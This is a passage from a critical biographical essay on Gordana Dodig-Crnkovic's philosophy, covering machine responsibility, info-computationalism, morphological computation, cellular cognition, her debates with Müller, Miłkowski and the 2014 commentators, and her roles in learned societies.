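The main objection is that a machine cannot bear responsibility, and that talking as if it could may give people an excuse. The philosopher John Danaher describes the first point in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). As machines act more independently, they will cause more good and bad outcomes but cannot be morally or legally responsible for them, which may leave harms for which nobody is responsible. Danaher thinks some of these gaps in responsibility may be welcome.

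In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Feier, Gogoll and Uhl studied how people assign blame after someone delegates a task to a machine, and concluded that artificial agents may help people evade punishment. They also warn of the opposite injustice, in which a human operator with little real control becomes the scapegoat for a technical failure. None of these critics is writing about Dodig-Crnkovic, but their concerns apply to her proposal.

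She replied in the 2011 chapter that requiring ethical behaviour from a robot does not "by any means" take responsibility away from the humans who design, produce and control it. The 2025 article repeats that delegation does not absolve humans, who retain ultimate responsibility. It also drops guilt and punishment as tools for regulating machines, because neither is relevant to a machine. The aim is to make the whole system behave better in future.

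This reply is partly convincing, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity and giving some to one party need not leave less for the others. If a surgeon and a hospital are both at fault for an injury, the surgeon's fault does not excuse the hospital. But the reply describes how people ought to treat delegation, while the worry about excuses is partly about what they will do. A manufacturer could accept her theory and still tell a court that the car made the decision. Preventing that would take legal rules about who investigates an accident and who pays, which, according to the 2025 article, still need to be developed.

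Dennett's account also fits people better than machines. A driver who expects blame may drive more carefully, but a car does not fear blame. It usually improves after an accident because its manufacturer changes the software or retrains it, so the pressure has to fall on the manufacturer. Calling the car "responsible" then adds little to saying that it has good ethical safeguards, and is more likely to mislead.

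The same question has since come up for software agents that carry out tasks for people or for one another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also defines delegation to include a transfer of responsibility and accountability. It describes present agents as severely lacking in the capacity to make moral decisions, and leaves open whether people should ever permit them to do so. Dodig-Crnkovic and her co-authors are more willing to give machines a role in moral decisions, provided humans continue to supervise them.

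## Collaborators, critics and learned societies

While writing about robots and cars, Dodig-Crnkovic kept extending info-computationalism, the theory of structure and change from her 2006 thesis. She did this largely as an editor. Four partnerships each led to at least one collection of essays, and she often used the contributors' ideas in her own papers.

### Four partnerships

Dodig-Crnkovic edited *Computation, Information, Cognition* (2007) with the philosopher Susan Stuart. In *Alan Turing's Legacy* (2012), she quotes an essay from the 2007 book by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who describes the universe as a computer that constantly works out its next state from its present one. She had written much the same in her thesis, and she has continued to cite Chaitin for the idea.

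Her longest partnership was with the mathematician Mark Burgin. They edited *Information and computation* (2011) and then wrote several papers classifying kinds of computation, a term that her thesis had used very broadly. In a later debate with the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, *Discussion on the Relationship between Computation, Information, Cognition, and Their Embodiment* (2023), she lists three definitions from this work:

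1. Computation is any transformation of information, or of something that represents it. On this definition, all of nature computes.
2. Computation is a transformation in separate steps. The computer pioneer Konrad Zuse and the physicist Stephen Wolfram pictured the universe this way.
3. Computation is the manipulation of symbols, as in a Turing machine.

A cooling cup of tea computes under the first definition but not the third. The list doesn't settle which definition is best, but it makes the disagreement clearer. Critics of pancomputationalism generally accept that symbol manipulation is computation but doubt that cooling tea is.

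The University of Gothenburg also lists a joint paper from 2024, "A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents". Agents had become central to her theory because she had made information relative to them. In *Info-computational Constructivism and Cognition* (2014), she points out that the same light feeds a plant and helps a person find the way. Her third example, a bat that gets no information from light, is a poor one because bats can see. An agent is anything that can act on its own behalf, and she extends the term to molecules and even elementary particles. She uses the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's actor model to describe how agents compute together. In this model, many units send each other messages without a common clock, so the whole system has no well-defined state at any moment, whereas a Turing machine always has one.

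The philosopher Raffaela Giovagnoli and Dodig-Crnkovic organised a symposium on natural computing at a world congress in 2012, the centenary of Turing's birth. Their book *Computing Nature* followed in 2013. A second symposium, in 2014, shared its theme with *Representation and Reality in Humans, Animals and Machines* (2017), which they also edited. They later wrote with A. Crucitti about robot-assisted surgery.

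From 2018 she worked with Marcin Schroeder on reviving natural philosophy, as the study of nature was called before science and philosophy separated. This work most likely led to two edited books, which Mälardalen University dates to 2019 and 2020. In Schroeder's own theory, information has a selective aspect (picking one possibility out of many) and a structural aspect (binding many things into one). Dodig-Crnkovic has drawn on his account of how minds and bodies develop together.

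### Computing with form

Her chapter in *Computing Nature* starts from a paper of 1952, in which Turing proposed a chemical explanation for the spots and stripes on animal skin. In a simple version of the model, two chemicals spread through a tissue. An activator, with concentration a, speeds up the production of both chemicals, and an inhibitor, with concentration h, slows down the production of the activator:

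∂a/∂t = f(a, h) + D₁∇²a

∂h/∂t = g(a, h) + D₂∇²h

Here f and g are the rates at which the reactions make or destroy each chemical, and the other terms describe how fast each one spreads. If the inhibitor spreads much faster than the activator, a small chance excess of activator can grow into a spot, while the inhibitor leaking out of it keeps the surroundings clear, so an even tissue can become spotted without a plan of where the spots go.

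Dodig-Crnkovic calls this process morphological computation, although Turing did not call it a computation. In her account, the distribution of the chemicals is the information, and their reactions and spreading are the computation. In *Morphological Computation and Learning to Learn In Natural Intelligent Systems And AI* (2020), she adds that the structure also acts as a program, since the present pattern determines what happens next at each point, and the result changes the pattern.

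Roboticists use the term "morphological computation" more narrowly than Dodig-Crnkovic does. They apply it to cases such as a soft robotic hand closing around an egg, where the hand's material gives way and the controller has less to calculate. Dodig-Crnkovic (2021), in *Natural Computational Architectures for Cognitive Info-Communication*, notes this difference and keeps the broader meaning, which includes cells and molecules.

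### From bacteria to minds

In *Modeling Life as Cognitive Info-Computation*, Dodig-Crnkovic (2014) went on to treat life as cognition. She took this idea from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who held that every organism cognises, with or without a nervous system. She defined primitive cognition as all the processes of self-generation, self-regulation and self-maintenance that let an organism survive by using information from its environment.

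Much of her evidence came from groups of bacteria. In quorum sensing, each bacterium releases a signalling molecule, and its concentration rises as the cells multiply. Once the concentration passes a threshold, the cells switch on certain genes together, for instance to build a protective film. She describes this as computation distributed over a network.

Dodig-Crnkovic was at first less consistent about single cells. In the other 2014 article, she wrote that "at the single-neuron level there is no cognition". But a neuron is a living cell, so it should have some cognition under Maturana and Varela's definition, which she adopts in the same article. By 2021 she had dropped the exception and wrote that each cell possesses cognition.

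Her *Sensing, Feeling, and Origins of Cognition* (2025) then asked what comes first in cognition, and set out four stages:

| Stage | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Detecting a condition | A bacterium's receptors detect glucose |
| Feeling | Registering the condition as good or bad | Starving bacteria change which genes are active |
| Affect | Adjusting the internal state in response | A cell adapts to heat |
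| Emotion | Coordinating body and behaviour, usually with a nervous system | A rodent freezes in fear |

She puts feeling so early because, she argues, sensing alone gives an organism no reason to prefer one response to another, so something else has to mark glucose as worth pursuing. This is a good argument for some kind of evaluation, but "feeling" normally means more than that. She says single cells need not have conscious experience, and calls what they do have "proto-subjectivity", the capacity to relate to the world according to their own needs.

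In *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (2026), Dodig-Crnkovic arranges minds along a spectrum from bacteria through fungi, plants, insects and octopuses to humans. She suggests asking what kind of mind an organism has rather than whether it has one. She reserves cognition proper for living things. She attributes only "proto-cognition" to materials that store traces of past events, such as shape-memory alloys, because they do not maintain themselves and nothing is good or bad for them. This limit is stricter than her 2023 view that artefacts could have cognitive capacities to varying degrees.

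The paper is less clear about experience. One table lists bacteria as having "no subjective experience", but another lists experience as present, at least minimally, from the start of life. She explains that words such as "sentience" refer at this level to regulation that responds to good and bad conditions. Yet her definition of sentience includes "meaningful experiences", so readers could easily think she is claiming that bacteria have experiences.

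She also predicts that if cognition depends on the organisation of a whole living system, disrupting the connections between its parts will impair adaptive behaviour even when local signalling still works. Her test case is the planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its whole body from a small piece. In the biologist Michael Levin's laboratory, researchers briefly blocked the channels through which planarian cells exchange electrical signals. Some pieces grew into worms with two heads, and these worms regrew two heads when the researchers cut them later, although their genes had not changed.

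These results support the view that tissues store information about the body's shape outside the genes. They are weaker evidence for calling this cognition, because a biologist who believes only that cells coordinate growth by long-range signals would also predict them.

### Does everything compute?

Dodig-Crnkovic and Müller (2009), in *A Dialogue Concerning Two World Systems*, took their form from Galileo's dialogue about the Earth and the Sun. They contrast a mechanistic picture of the world, in which the properties of a whole follow from its parts and the observer stands outside, with an info-computational one, in which wholes have new properties and the observer is part of the system. Vincent Müller, a philosopher then at Anatolia College in Greece, does not really defend the mechanistic picture. He wants to know what "everything computes" means, and offers a range of readings. The most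 important are:

- The universe is a computer.
- All processes are computations.
- All processes can be described as computations, because being a computation is nothing more than being described as one.
- All processes can be described as computations, because this is useful in science.
- All processes can be described as if they were computations.

Dodig-Crnkovic accepted all the claims, after changing the last to say that physical processes can be "modeled" as computations. But the claims do not fit together well, because if computation exists only in our descriptions, it cannot also be a basic fact about a universe that existed before anyone described it.

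Müller then asked what would count as evidence against the theory. She answered that pancomputationalism is a research programme, to be judged by how much people learn from it. She compared it with atomism, which was enormously productive even though atoms turned out to be divisible and the void not to be empty. Müller replied that she had defended only the claim that computational descriptions are useful, which is weaker than the thesis she had put forward.

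He is right about this, and the comparison with atomism supports his point. Physicists finally accepted atoms in the early twentieth century, after several independent methods gave about the same figure for the number of atoms in a given amount of matter, but pancomputationalism has no comparable result.

She said that a change nobody could understand as computation would refute her view. Alpha decay, her first research subject, might be such a change. In the dialogue she requires a computation to have a mechanism that makes its behaviour predictable, and nobody can predict when a particular nucleus will decay. In 2023, however, she wrote that the language of information and computation also covers statistical regularities, and a half-life is one. If a statistical regularity is enough to make a process computational, it is hard to think of any physical process that would refute her view.

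They also disagreed about whether computation causes anything. When a computer's output is 0, a switch inside it may be in position A. Müller argued that the physical process moves the switch and the computation itself does nothing, since different hardware could produce the same 0 without that switch. Dodig-Crnkovic answered that computers control robots and launch rockets. Müller had never denied that; he was asking whether they do so because of their computation or their physics. Her theory suggests a better answer, that computation is the physical process, but then calling the process a computation adds no new cause.

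### The commentaries of 2014

The journal *Constructivist Foundations* published Dodig-Crnkovic's 2014 article with responses from other researchers. Constructivists hold that agents build their knowledge rather than copy it from the world. She argued that building knowledge is a form of natural computation. In her view, the world is only "proto-information" until an agent interacts with it, and she compares this proto-information to Immanuel Kant's thing in itself.

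The systems scientist Manfred Füllsack was sympathetic but doubted that the approach needed a new label. He also saw a problem with defining information as a difference in one system that makes a difference in another. This definition requires two systems, so if there is no reality without an observer, as some constructivists believe, the world must have been divided in two from the beginning. Dodig-Crnkovic can avoid this because she allows the world to exist unobserved. But she then needs some reason to think that the unobserved world is made of information, and the way it appears to agents can't provide one. The commentary *Information, Computation and Mind* raises the similar question of how constructivism can be reconciled with the view that all of nature computes.

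Søren Brier of Copenhagen Business School gave the harshest response. In *Phenomenological Computation?*, he objected that nobody had defined natural computing theoretically or implemented it, and that it left out subjective experience. He also thought Dodig-Crnkovic was wrong to claim support from Maturana and Varela, whose theory rests on different assumptions about what exists.

In the article, Dodig-Crnkovic had answered an earlier version of Brier's point about experience. She wrote that different levels of nature need different vocabularies, and that physicists can explain heat by the motion of molecules although no single molecule is hot. The comparison shows that a gap between vocabularies need not be permanent. But Brier's objection stands, because physicists can calculate the pressure and temperature of a gas from the motion of its molecules, and nobody has done anything similar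 for pain.

Others wanted to add to the theory. Ehresmann, in *A Mathematical Model for Info-computationalism* (2014), proposed a model in which each local process is computable in the ordinary sense but the behaviour of the whole is not. Dodig-Crnkovic needs this kind of result for her claim that nature goes beyond the Turing machine, although a mathematical model cannot show that any real organism works this way. Gershenson, in *Info-computationalism or Materialism?* (2014), argued that both views in his title are limited and that researchers need to use them together. Gianfranco Basti, later her co-author on machine responsibility, wrote about quantum field theory.

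In her reply, *Why we need Info-computational Constructivism* (2014), she acknowledged that the theory was young and still had many gaps, some of which the commentators had pointed out.

### The debate with Miłkowski

Miłkowski, of the Polish Academy of Sciences, was a more sympathetic critic than Müller. He accepts that organisms compute and that computation need not mean a Turing machine. He also concedes that a concept can apply to everything without being empty. Every physical event has a location, for example, but saying where it happened is still informative. The concept of computation would risk becoming empty if people could ascribe any computation to any process, so that a wall could count as running a chess program. Dodig-Crnkovic agrees that this would be nonsense.

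His objection is about explanation. Describing a cash machine's computation explains why it pays out when someone inserts a valid card and types the right code, and what would happen if the code were wrong. But many facts need no such mechanism, and his example is the number of socks he has lost in his life. He therefore reserves the word "computation" for mechanisms that evolution or a designer has selected, and that can fail. A bacterium's sensing system qualifies, but a rolling stone does not, because there is nothing it is supposed to do.

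Dodig-Crnkovic replied that one critic's argument depends on an old idea of computation, limited to Turing machines and simple automata. Her reply does not address his argument, since he had explicitly allowed for unconventional kinds of computation.

Her second reply is better. Physicists often make a hard problem easy by translating it, for instance from ordinary coordinates into polar ones, which give a position by distance and angle. Translating physics into the language of information may likewise give new insight, which is a good reason to try it. She goes too far in claiming that there is "always a cognitive gain", because some translations make a problem harder. Calculating an orbit in polar coordinates also doesn't show what the solar system is made of. Like her reply to Müller, this one defends a useful description, not a claim about what the universe is.

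She also compared information and computation to matter and energy, which are everywhere without being trivial. But energy's universality is informative because energy is conserved, which rules out many imaginable processes. She offers no law of computation that similarly rules anything out. Miłkowski answered that the numbers we use to count apples are not apples. He thinks that physical things have informational structure, just as they have mathematical properties, but that this structure must belong to something physical.

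### Can a cell cognise?

She is in a stronger position on this question. Miłkowski agrees that bacteria, fungi and plants may have cognitive processes, because they control their behaviour adaptively, and he ends by endorsing cognition without neurons. Unlike the claim that everything computes, the claim that cells cognise excludes some things, such as stones and thermostats. A thermostat does not cognise because no temperature is good or bad for it.

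Miłkowski and Dodig-Crnkovic still disagree over whether each field may define "cognition" for itself. Miłkowski, a pluralist, thinks biologists may use the word for adaptive control while researchers in another field require language or mental representation. Dodig-Crnkovic wants one account for all living things, and regards the idea that only humans have cognition as outdated.

His pluralism seems preferable, because biologists and linguists often ask different questions. It also protects her view from becoming trivial. Dodig-Crnkovic wrote in 2020 that cognition is synonymous with the process of life, but if that were literally true, saying that a cell cognises would only mean that it is alive. The 2026 definition avoids this by requiring an organism to acquire, transform, store and use information to regulate its behaviour. Biologists can investigate how well a given cell does each of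 these.

### Societies and editorial boards

Dodig-Crnkovic is a past president of IS4SI, the International Society for the Study of Information. Her biography at Mälardalen University does not give the years or describe what she did in the post. She was taking part in the field's meetings by June 2015, when she gave an invited talk on interdisciplinary research at a summit in Vienna and presented a paper with Burgin.

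Her involvement in the European Computing and Philosophy conferences is also only partly documented. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists her report on the seventh conference, held in Barcelona in July 2009, where Floridi spoke as president of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy. That association was one of the two bodies behind the 2012 world congress, where she organised the symposium with Giovagnoli and a second one, on social computing, with Judith Simon. The Mälardalen biography lists no office for her in the association.

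She is on the editorial boards of two book series, the World Scientific Series in Information Studies and Springer's SAPERE, which covers applied philosophy, epistemology and ethics. *Computing Nature* was the seventh volume of SAPERE, and the series has published several of her papers. Scholars in small fields often publish in series they help run, but this makes the SAPERE volumes weaker evidence of outside interest in her theory than the debates with Müller and Miłkowski.

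She is an external member of Prague's Karel Čapek Center for Values in Science and Technology, which the Czech Academy of Sciences and Charles University set up.
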